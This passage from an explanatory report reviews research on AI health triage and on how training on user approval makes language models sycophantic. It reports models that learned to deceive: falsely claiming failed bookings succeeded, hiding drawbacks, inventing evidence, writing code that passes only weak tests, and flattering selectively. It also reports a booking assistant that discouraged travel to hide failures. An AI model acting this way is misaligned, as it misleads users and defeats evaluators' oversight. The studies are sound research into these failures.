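| Patient-style message, answered freely | 50% |
| The same patient-style message, answered with one letter | 21% |

The 50% figure is close to the original result, but the free answers were often reasonable. For possible ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't test. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, graded all the free answers by their main recommendation, so this advice often counted as "within 24–48 hours". A physician reviewed 23 of the free answers, chosen to include many difficult ones, and rated 20 as safe. The physician also disagreed with the original study that the asthma case was clearly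 an emergency.

Format did not always affect the results in this direction. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, on a different asthma case, three of five models recommended emergency care in at most 24% of trials when they had to choose a letter, but in every trial when they could answer freely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had claimed that natural conversation restores the models' performance, but they withdrew that claim after the larger test. They also caution that the models generated new answers for each format, so the results can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the graders scored it.

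The six models' 17% is not directly comparable with ChatGPT Health's 52% either, because the 52% covers all 16 versions of each emergency vignette, while the retest used only the basic version. ChatGPT Health had made one error on the four basic vignettes, or 25%. The retest shows that the headline figure depends partly on the format and the choice of cases, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health was safe.

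Letting people converse with a chatbot may help less than OpenAI's response implies. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a trial in which 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom received medical scenarios and used either a chatbot or their usual source of information. When researchers entered the full scenarios themselves, the chatbots identified 95% of the conditions and recommended the right action 56% of the time. When participants described the scenarios in conversation, those figures fell to 34% and 44%, partly because people left out important details.

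A good advisor would ask for those details, but current systems do so inconsistently. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) tested AI health agents in multi-turn conversations. Even weak models reliably recognised obvious emergencies, but the same model might question one patient thoroughly and advise the next before asking enough.

In other tests, the errors went in opposite directions. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, 88% of the models' errors overstated the urgency. With the default prompt, the models correctly identified both emergencies every time but only 13% of the cases suitable for self-care. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, which used Japanese symptom descriptions, the model repeatedly failed to recommend urgent care for patients with serious warning signs. An assessor who had seen only one of these tests could easily have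 misjudged whether such advisors tend to overstate or understate risk.

Newer models may make fewer errors in both directions. In June 2026, OpenAI announced in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* that GPT-5.5 Instant was better at recognising when a user may need urgent care. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* later tested ChatGPT-5.5 on questions about breathing problems. The model under-triaged 4.7% of cases and over-triaged 5.3%, but it under-triaged 8% of high-risk cases (4 of 50). ChatGPT Health had answered different questions in January, so the lower figures do not show whether it would now send the same asthma patient to the emergency department.

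## What training on approval has done to language models

ChatGPT Health's errors could have come from incentives, poor judgement or the design of the test. A training experiment can separate these explanations because it compares the same model before and after training that rewards it for pleasing people. Most such experiments have found that models learn to make things sound better than they are. But these experiments mostly used small models, with other models standing in for the people.

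### Why early ratings reward optimism

In the usual form of RLHF, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a rater will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. The description of the cheapest set doesn't mention resolution, and 30% of such sets have 8K. A suitable purchase is worth 1 to the shopper, an unsuitable one –1, and no purchase 0. If the chatbot admits that it doesn't know the resolution, the shopper buys nothing and gets 0. If it claims that the set has 8K, the shopper buys it and expects to gain 1, but the purchase is worth –0.4 on average (0.3 – 0.7).

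Raters who judge both conversations as soon as they end will prefer the one with the false claim, because they use that claim to predict how the purchase will turn out. If they waited until the television arrived, they would usually prefer the honest answer. Rating early in effect sets D, the future loss from a miss, to zero.

Training can turn a small bias into a large one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as a tendency to endorse a false belief that the user has signalled. The paper represents the strength of training with a number, N, with larger values pushing the model further towards the highest-scoring answers. Picking the best of N answers illustrates the effect. If 12% of a chatbot's answers contain a false reassurance and raters score those highest, the top-scoring answer out of ten will contain one 72% of the time.

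### Advice on televisions, restaurants and courses

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether early ratings have this effect. In each shopping scenario, a chatbot could see descriptions of three products, some of which left out a feature. The customer, played by the language model Llama-3.1-70B, had one absolute requirement and had to ask the chatbot about it before deciding whether to buy. The same model also acted as the rater, comparing conversations with two shops' chatbots and choosing the more satisfying one. The team used 10,000 such comparisons to train two much smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

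They measured true utility much as in the television example. No purchase scored 0 and an unsuitable one –1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction ratings also converted to a scale from –1 to 1:

| When the rater judged the chatbot | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
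| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | –0.71 |
| After seeing a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by Llama-2-7B itself | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Only unsuitable purchases score below zero, so a utility of –0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked what they needed. Yet their satisfaction was near the top of the scale. When Llama-3-8B was trained to recommend restaurants and online courses, immediate satisfaction also rose while true utility fell.

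The second and third rows show the team's remedy, hindsight simulation. After the customer decides, a model generates what happens next, such as the discovery that the new television isn't 8K. The rater compares the chatbots only after seeing this outcome. The simulated outcome may be wrong, but the chatbot can't improve it by exaggerating, because the simulation doesn't depend on its claims about the product. This is why even a small model's less accurate simulations helped.

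The remedy is incomplete because the customer learns only about the product they bought. In one scenario, two dishwashers had the adjustable racks that the customer needed, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. That customer would discover that the racks were adjustable, but not that another model had them for $180 less. The training penalised false claims about the chosen product but did little to discourage the chatbot from leaving out the others.

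Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants received a requirement, asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the chatbot again, and chose whether to return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated outcomes |
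|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | –0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were nearly the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest version. The study covered just ten scenarios, and participants weren't spending their own money. Real shoppers might check a product description before paying.

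### Claims that stop following the evidence

The customers' losses don't show whether training had confused the chatbots about the products or had made them stop reporting what they knew. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, examined this using the models from the shopping experiment. They varied what the chatbot knew about one feature of the cheapest product, and recorded how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had what the customer wanted:

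| What the chatbot knew | Positive claims before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The description didn't specify | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the chatbot had grounds for 73% of its positive claims. After training, it had grounds for 39%. Because the three conditions were equally common, a chatbot that always made the claim would have had grounds for it 33% of the time. A customer could therefore learn very little from the trained chatbot's positive claims.

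To estimate what the model believed, the team asked it a multiple-choice question about the feature and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. The link between these probabilities and the model's claims weakened sharply after training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth, more than confused about it. They call this "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. Their conclusion assumes that the multiple-choice answers reflect the beliefs the model draws on in conversation.

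They also looked for paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. After allowing for other kinds of misleading language, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 in the customer's utility before training and 0.89 after training. This finding is less certain than the one about features, because another language model identified the paltering, and people who labelled the same kinds of text seldom agreed with one another.

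The effects were also much weaker outside the shopping scenarios. Across 2,400 scenarios in which the model played 100 different kinds of assistant, the four measured forms of misleading language rose by about 8 to 10%, compared with 27 to 58% in shopping.

### Raters who could have found the mistake

The rater in the shopping experiment couldn't have known the truth at the time. An earlier experiment used human evaluators who could have found it but had little time to look. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run.

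Training raised evaluators' approval of the model's answers by 6 or 9 percentage points, depending on the reward model, and of its programs by 14 points, but correctness barely changed. Evaluators also became worse at spotting errors. In one version of the question-answering test, they accepted 41% of the model's wrong answers before this training and 65% afterwards.

The trained models had learned to exploit how evaluators checked their work. The question-answering model invented evidence or quoted selectively from the passage. Programmers in a pilot study had typically tried only two or three simple tests, so the team roughly imitated their checking by rewarding the programming model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write programs that passed such tests but failed harder ones.

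Hindsight would help in such cases only if the outcome exposed the error. A user who runs a faulty program on simple inputs may never find out that it is faulty.

### Flattering some users or all of them

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback in this second setting was unrealistic, because users who took the harmful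 action always enjoyed it.

The model could also learn to mislead selectively. In a therapy-like setting, only 2% of users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. It learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and encouraged the behaviour, while giving everyone else suitable advice. An assessor who tested such a model as an average user would probably find nothing wrong. Harmful behaviour also emerged in larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

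Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, asked what happens when a model can't tell which users want flattery. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on simulated users' emotional reactions and varied the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The forum's readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

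Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not to blame. Training without validation-seeking users barely changed that figure, but each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of such users raised it by 3 to 4 points. The model also cleared more of the posters who were blameless and distinguished the two groups as well as before, so training had in effect lowered its threshold for clearing a poster.

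The shopping chatbot also got worse at distinguishing present features from absent ones. This ability fell by about a third on the measure Zhang and colleagues used, which separates it from a general readiness to say yes. Training on approval can therefore shift an advisor's threshold for saying yes, make it worse at telling cases apart, or do both.

Asking for honesty did not measurably protect users. When at-fault posters asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong, training still raised its endorsement of them by 11 points, compared with 13 points for posters who made no request. But when the team revealed each user's goal during training, the model mostly limited its flattery to posters who wanted validation. It cleared at least 96% of them, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. This helps to reconcile the two experiments, because Williams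 and colleagues had given their model clues about its users.

### Competing for an audience

Competition can have a similar effect. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two 8-billion-parameter models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Simulated audiences compared two messages at a time, and the models learned from the winners. After one type of training, Llama's sales pitches won about 56% of comparisons against the untrained model's. Human participants preferred the trained model's pitches at almost the same rate, in 520 of 925 choices.

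El and Zou report that misrepresentation also rose by 14%, but this is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about one extra pitch in 300. The largest increase was in social media posts by the other model, Qwen, where disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In Llama's posts, disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

In Hörner and Onuchic's model, competition can keep an informed speaker honest, but only because the judge knows enough to reject some false answers. El and Zou's audiences chose between messages without seeing the product descriptions or news articles the messages were based on, so a message could win with a false detail that sounded plausible.

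### Thumbs-up ratings in real products

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

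Before release, OpenAI's GPT-4o update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the users' reactions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the problem on paying too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

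This evidence comes from a widely used product, but it can't isolate the effect of the ratings because OpenAI changed several things at once. It also shows a vendor protecting its reputation, because OpenAI acted within days on a problem that the model's training had failed to penalise.

Other developers have had similar problems with live ratings. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes an earlier system that learned to predict positive reactions from users. It improved results in live use but also created pressure to game the reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a commercial chatbot, explains why its developers did not train directly on such predictions. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the predictions rewarded flattery. Users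 also rarely gave one to a clarifying question, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions. In medical triage, that second bias would discourage an advisor from asking for the details it needs.

### What newer and larger models show

Outsiders can't retrain the leading commercial models, so they can't repeat the training experiments on them. They can test the finished products, which shows how a model behaves but not which part of its training caused the behavior.

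In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues told several larger models to serve both a user and an institution with its own interests. Unsupported claims rose by about 26% in GPT-4o-mini and 27% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Like the bluffing in the Confidence Game, the increase was a response to instructions, so it doesn't show that training on approval had made either model less truthful.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy first, one told to be mildly sycophantic, one told to be strongly sycophantic, and one given none of these instructions. All four scored between 53% and 54% on a test of general knowledge. But when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version finished with the right answer 82% of the time, the one without these instructions 60%, and the strongly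 sycophantic one 9%.

In a separate study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions. They rated the accuracy-first version 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary model. Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the ordinary one. A developer would therefore have lost approval by making the ordinary model more accurate under pressure and gained little by making it more flattering.

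Participants may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone more than its independence. The study also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, and the policy questions had no agreed right answer, so it doesn't show that people prefer a wrong answer to a right one. When another 198 participants did writing tasks, which version gave them feedback made no detectable difference to the quality of their finished emails.

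### When training could make an advisor overcautious

In nearly all of these experiments, models hid drawbacks: a missing feature, a failed booking, the harm in a bad habit or the user's own fault. The clearest exception comes from the booking experiment. Besides falsely claiming success, the model learned to talk users out of travelling after the tool had failed, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. It overstated the trip's drawbacks because a user who no longer wanted a ticket wouldn't notice that the booking had failed. Camara and Dupuis's expert advises against a start-up for a similar reason.

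Williams and colleagues tried to stop the lying by using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, but this made the problem worse. The filtering led the booking assistant to stop falsely claiming success and instead discourage users from booking, a kind of misreporting that was harder to detect.

Severe penalties for missing dangers could also produce needless warnings, since they have the same effect as a high D. Developers do penalise harmful answers, which is known to make chatbots refuse some harmless requests. But refusing is different from exaggerating a risk, because a chatbot that won't discuss a medicine hasn't told the user how dangerous it is.

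The triage tests in which 88% of errors overstated the urgency are more relevant, but they didn't compare the models before and after safety training, so they can't show whether that training caused the overstatement. Safety training also doesn't always make a model cautious. When Williams and colleagues drew up to 75% of their training data from safety datasets, the therapy chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behaviour.

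The evidence that training teaches models to exaggerate is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it teaches them to reassure. But the experiments mostly rewarded models for pleasing someone who wanted good news. A hospital that feared lawsuits over missed emergencies would train its advisor with different rewards.

### Approval without a reputation

These models faced almost no later penalty for bad advice. The shopping chatbot sold one product to each customer. Zhang and colleagues' model held longer conversations, but its reward depended on how the user felt at the end, and users didn't return remembering bad advice. Williams and colleagues mostly trained on conversations of one or two exchanges. They tried up to ten, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly.

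The experiments therefore show what training on approval does when D is close to zero. They don't show whether a model would learn to tell the truth in minor cases so that users would believe it in an important one, as Sobel's enemy does. *CharacterFlywheel* came closer to rewarding that behavior by predicting whether a user would continue a conversation, but people may continue because a chatbot is entertaining, whether or not they trust it. To find out whether a model can learn to manage its reputation, developers would have to reward it over many consultations with the same user, and that user would have to discover and remember at least some of its errors.

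## How people's reliance changes with experience

The users in the economic models apply Bayes' rule to every report and outcome they see. In experiments where people consult the same advisor several times, real users differ from that ideal in some ways and only seem to in others. Studies of alarms and weather warnings add evidence about advisors that are wrong most of the time.

### Five conversations with one advisor

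*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments on whether people learn which AI advisors to trust. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. In the first four conversations, the advisor was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the team recorded how often participants switched to its answer.

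The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, but the 128 in the second did not. In both experiments, the fifth conversation was about a question the participant was unsure about. In the third experiment, the team randomly chose which of the 420 students would learn the answers. In that experiment, the fifth conversation was about a question the participant had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, so the advisor was always arguing for a wrong answer.

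| Share who switched to the advisor's answer | Advisor always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, outcomes shown | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure, outcomes not shown | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, outcomes shown | 67% | – | 21% |
| Confident and correct, outcomes not shown | 38% | – | 48% |

Participants who saw the outcomes learned which advisors to trust. For those who didn't, an advisor that had been wrong four times out of four was as persuasive as one that had been right every time. The 10-point gap in the last row of the table could easily be due to chance. About half of the people in the third experiment received one-line hints instead of conversations, and the table leaves them out. Hints changed fewer minds, but like conversations, they lost influence after a run of errors only when participants saw the outcomes.

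The participants in the 67% gave up a correct answer because an advisor that had been right four times argued for a wrong one. Only 38% did so after the same four truthful conversations when they weren't shown the outcomes. Sobel's enemy also turns from truthful to misleading advice when an important decision comes up. Feedback protected people from an advisor that was always bad, but it also made a good record more useful to an advisor that later turned bad.

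### What a Bayesian user would have done

Even a Bayesian user would have learned little without seeing outcomes. The advisor disagreed with each participant on two of the first four questions regardless of its record, so participants couldn't judge its reliability from the number of disagreements. They did have some evidence of their own, because many saw through the false arguments. In the second experiment's first four conversations, advisors that were always right won 83% of disagreements, while advisors that were always wrong won 53%. But the participants who saw through the false arguments trusted the advisor no less in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

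When users can see whether the advice was right, following an advisor after several errors can be reasonable if they started with a firm, favourable opinion of it. Suppose a user expects an AI to be right 80% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had seen it get eight out of ten answers right. After four more correct answers, the estimate rises to 12/14, or 86%. After two correct answers and two errors it falls to 71%, and after four errors to 57%. The unsure participants rated their own answers as about 60% likely to be right. With that much confidence in their own answers, this user would still follow the advisor that had been right half the time, and would narrowly reject the one that had always been wrong.

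The 80% in the first row of the table is not necessarily a mistake. The 61% is harder to justify, although the team estimated that about 40% of unsure participants would have switched by chance. A user with no earlier opinion of the advisor would have taken its wrong answers on all four two-choice questions as a reason to pick the opposite of what it advised.

If the confident participants really were 95% sure, four correct answers from an advisor should not have been enough to change their minds. But across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, and those who saw outcomes had just learned that two of their surest answers were wrong. Deferring to an advisor with a perfect record was sensible, even though it led them to a wrong answer in this case.

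Participants were much worse at working out why an advisor was wrong than at noticing that it was. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong advisor 2.5 out of 7 for reliability. But they rated honest error and deliberate instruction as about equally likely causes (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), although all the false answers came from instructions. The opportunist in Benabou and Laroque's model also depends on people being unable to tell deliberate deception from honest error.

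Some of the advisors' success also had little to do with evidence. When an AI advisor's opening message flattered the participant, the odds that the participant would come to accept its answer were about 2.5 times as high. This is a correlation, since the researchers did not control which conversations contained flattery.

### AI advisors and human advisors

As Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) recount in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, people stopped using simple algorithmic tools after seeing even minor errors, and judged the tools more harshly than they would a human advisor. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this "algorithm aversion" in 2015. Other researchers found "algorithm appreciation", in which people preferred an algorithm's judgement to a human's. In 2023, Dhuliawala and colleagues traced how trust recovered after a system gave wrong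 recommendations on multiple-choice maths and trivia questions, though this system, like the advisors in the other studies, could not argue with its users.

The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues compared the conversational AI GPT-5 with human advisors. Some of the 386 participants acted as advisors. The rest saw the outcomes, and nobody told them whether their advisor was human or AI, though 94% of those talking to the AI guessed correctly.

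| Share who switched to the advisor's answer | AI advisor | Human advisor |
|---|---|---|
| First conversation | 83% | 50% |
| Fifth conversation, advisor always right before | 90% | 51% |
| Fifth conversation, advisor right half the time before | 55% | 45% |

Part of the older finding still holds. Compared with a perfect record, a mixed one lowered the AI's persuasiveness by 35 percentage points and the human advisors' by only 6, a drop that could be due to chance. But the AI was so much more persuasive to begin with that, after two errors in four conversations, it was still about as persuasive as a human who had made none. People can therefore be averse to a machine's errors and still rely more on machines overall.

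The human advisors, however, were other participants rather than experts, and 48% of the time they had to argue against the answer they had originally given. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's, and they made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they defended a true answer. A doctor or lawyer would presumably have gained more from a record of being right.

Trust in the AI had little room to grow, rising from 83% in the first conversation to 90% in the fifth. This rise is not statistically significant, but it understates the effect of a good record because the AI defended a true answer more often in the first conversation than in the fifth. In a comparison that balances this difference, trust rose from 74% to 90%.

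### How far one error moves a belief

In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, 577 American adults watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams, of which it got one, three or five wrong. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate, and who didn't mind risk, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Going from one error to five lowered the average bid by 6 cents, but would have lowered that person's bid by 20. Participants had to write their own prompts, and doubts about doing so may have kept bids low even for the most accurate tool.

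The team expected errors on easy diagrams to do more harm, as earlier studies had found for tasks described to people as easy. But bids were 23 cents after errors on the simplest diagrams and 25 cents after errors on the most complex, not a significant difference. An advisor that fails at something anyone could do may therefore lose no more credibility than one that fails at something hard.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured beliefs directly in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Their 240 participants used a simulated AI for ten rounds each of grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. After each round, they saw whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right next time. On average, they changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. By that rule, the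 user who starts at 80% should drop to 73% after one error and need four successes to get back to 80%, much as one error cancelled about five successes in the drug example. A typical participant starting at 80% would drop only to about 76%.

Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy also carried over from one task to the next, although its actual accuracy differed between tasks. Participants who finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next about 3 to 4 points higher. An AI that gains credibility by correcting grammar can therefore keep some of it when recommending a hotel.

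The average combines two very different responses. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the same data and found that 67% of the time, people did not change their estimate after seeing the outcome. When they did change it, they moved about 95% as far as Bayes' rule implies. The 95% figure overstates how well people updated, because it excludes the times they should have changed their estimate but didn't. People were more likely to change their estimate when the outcome was more surprising.

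Participants who never changed their estimates in 30 rounds finished off by 30 points on average, compared with 21 for the rest, even though they had seen equally surprising outcomes. An unchanged estimate doesn't prove that someone learned nothing, because they may have rounded their answer or grown tired of adjusting the slider.

Many real advisors give no probabilities, only a verdict such as "high risk". Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied how people respond to such verdicts. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the information.) They showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. An AI then said "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. The AI was right 76% of the time. Participants' estimates favored the correct answer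 62% of the time before the advice and only 66% after it, so most people would have done better by copying the AI.

Participants changed their estimates most when they had seemed most certain. Those who gave at most a 10% chance that someone was over 21 raised their average estimate from 2.5% to 32% when the AI disagreed. Those who started between 40% and 50% raised theirs by only about 8 points. Under Bayes' rule, the second group should have raised their estimates more. The AI answered "over" for 83% of people who were over 21 and 30% of those who weren't, so that answer should multiply the odds by about 2.8. This would raise an estimate of 2.5% to 7%, and one of 45% to 69%.

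This calculation assumes the AI's opinion is independent of the participant's, which is doubtful when both judge the same photograph. If their errors overlap, participants should give the AI's opinion less weight in both cases, which makes the small changes look less like a mistake and the large ones look worse. The large changes probably happen because people who say 2.5% don't really mean it, and an AI's disagreement reminds them that they might be wrong.

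About half the participants knew how accurate the AI was, but they revised their estimates in much the same way as the others. Kovach and colleagues also found that people gave the next piece of advice slightly less weight after advice that seemed plainly wrong, such as a verdict that contradicted something they felt sure of and did not reconsider. This effect almost disappeared once the team controlled for other differences.

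### False alarms and silence

People can trust an advisor that warns of danger in two ways. They can comply, by acting when it warns, and they can rely on its silence, by taking no precautions when it doesn't. One measure of trust can't cover both. In the imaginary clinic, 60% of the honest advisor's warnings were false alarms, compared with 83% of the strategic advisor's. But for both advisors, 5% of the patients called "low risk" deteriorated, so a clinician should comply less with the strategic advisor's warnings and rely equally on both advisors' reassurances.

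The cry-wolf effect is a loss of compliance caused by false alarms. A Bayesian user would stop complying only if false alarms made the danger seem too unlikely to justify responding. If a quarter of tornado warnings are followed by a tornado, and sheltering takes ten minutes, the user should shelter every time. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) notes that in laboratory experiments, people respond to alarms in proportion to how likely they think the danger is. People who did this would ignore most tornado warnings.

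Designers usually accept many false alarms to avoid misses. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes this as a fail-safe approach, with thresholds so low that the slightest deviation from normal sets off an alarm. The public may encourage this approach by criticizing misses more than false alarms. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean, which people later judged justified although no eruption followed, with the lasting criticism of officials who failed to warn of eruptions at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia and elsewhere. Forecasters who expect this reaction have the same reason to overstate risk as an advisor with a high D (the future loss from a miss).

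#### Tornado warnings

About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, so people might learn to ignore them. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false, even after allowing for how often tornadoes struck, how strong they were and how early the warning came. This is indirect evidence that false alarms lead people to ignore warnings, because the study counted casualties and not how many people took shelter.

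Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of a real tornado warning about what they had done in response. Residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. Yet the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict how common its residents thought they were. If false alarms reduced compliance, they seem to have done so without people knowing accurately how common they were.

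People who receive tornado warnings would find it hard to keep a record of false alarms, because the National Weather Service does not announce that a warning was false and people disagree about what counts. Some of the residents Trainor and colleagues surveyed considered a tornado that changed direction a near miss, while others called a warning false if their own property had never been at risk. Residents see only some of the outcomes, and each may be counting false alarms differently.

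Lim and colleagues later surveyed more than 4,000 people in twelve southeastern states and found no cry-wolf effect. A county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether people acted on warnings. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to have acted, perhaps because those who follow the weather closely notice more warnings and more false alarms. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false, and the average false-alarm rate was about 87%. With so many counties near the maximum, rates may have varied too little for the surveys to detect a modest effect.

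Research by Ripberger and colleagues, which both teams cite, found that misses, like false alarms, lowered trust in the National Weather Service, and that people with less trust were less inclined to respond to future warnings. Together, the tornado studies suggest that false alarms probably reduce compliance somewhat, but that most people do not give up on warnings that are wrong three times out of four.

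#### Alerts in hospitals

Hospital staff receive far more warnings than people in tornado country and can often check a patient at once, and they do seem to start ignoring them. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies on the effects of alerts. Of these, 30 reported mainly negative effects and 14 positive ones. Staff ignored alarms, including some that could have signalled real deterioration, and in some hospitals they deliberately switched alarms off.

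Treating every ignored alert as false can count users' mistakes against the advisor. At Penda, most red alerts were sound, but few were fully followed. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) assumes that the share of drug-safety alerts that clinicians override is close to the share that are false. It relies on this assumption when it compares those alerts with its own, of which between 25% and 66% were correct.

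The clearest field evidence on AI alerts comes from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals ran the Epic Sepsis Model. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* reports that in an independent test at one medical centre, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients in hospital. Its manufacturer later replaced it. Staff had good reason to distrust its alerts and even more reason to distrust the absence of one, but a clinician's screen doesn't show when an alert is missing.

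Muting early alerts can also hide later, more useful ones. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the second version of the model on records from one regional health system. Many hospitals let staff mute its alerts for a while, so the researchers simulated this. The model's ability to rank patients who would develop sepsis above those who wouldn't fell to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Patients who developed sepsis had often set off an alert too early, and muting it hid the later alerts, which came when treatment was becoming urgent.

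A driving study suggests that false alarms can do this kind of damage within minutes. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, an early warning sound helped people spot road hazards about 0.4 seconds sooner, even when only 80% of the sounds were well timed. In a second experiment, where the errors included false alarms, drivers gained nothing from the warnings, even when 80% were correct. The two experiments also differed in how common hazards were, so false alarms may not be the whole explanation.

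### Overriding advice to look skilled

A user may reject advice they believe. In *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, Weitzner (2024) explains how this can result from the user's concern for their own reputation, rather than from the advisor's reputation. In his model, a worker sees an algorithm's forecast and then makes their own. A manager can see both forecasts and then learns the outcome. The worker knows their own skill, but the manager doesn't, and the worker wants to look skilled.

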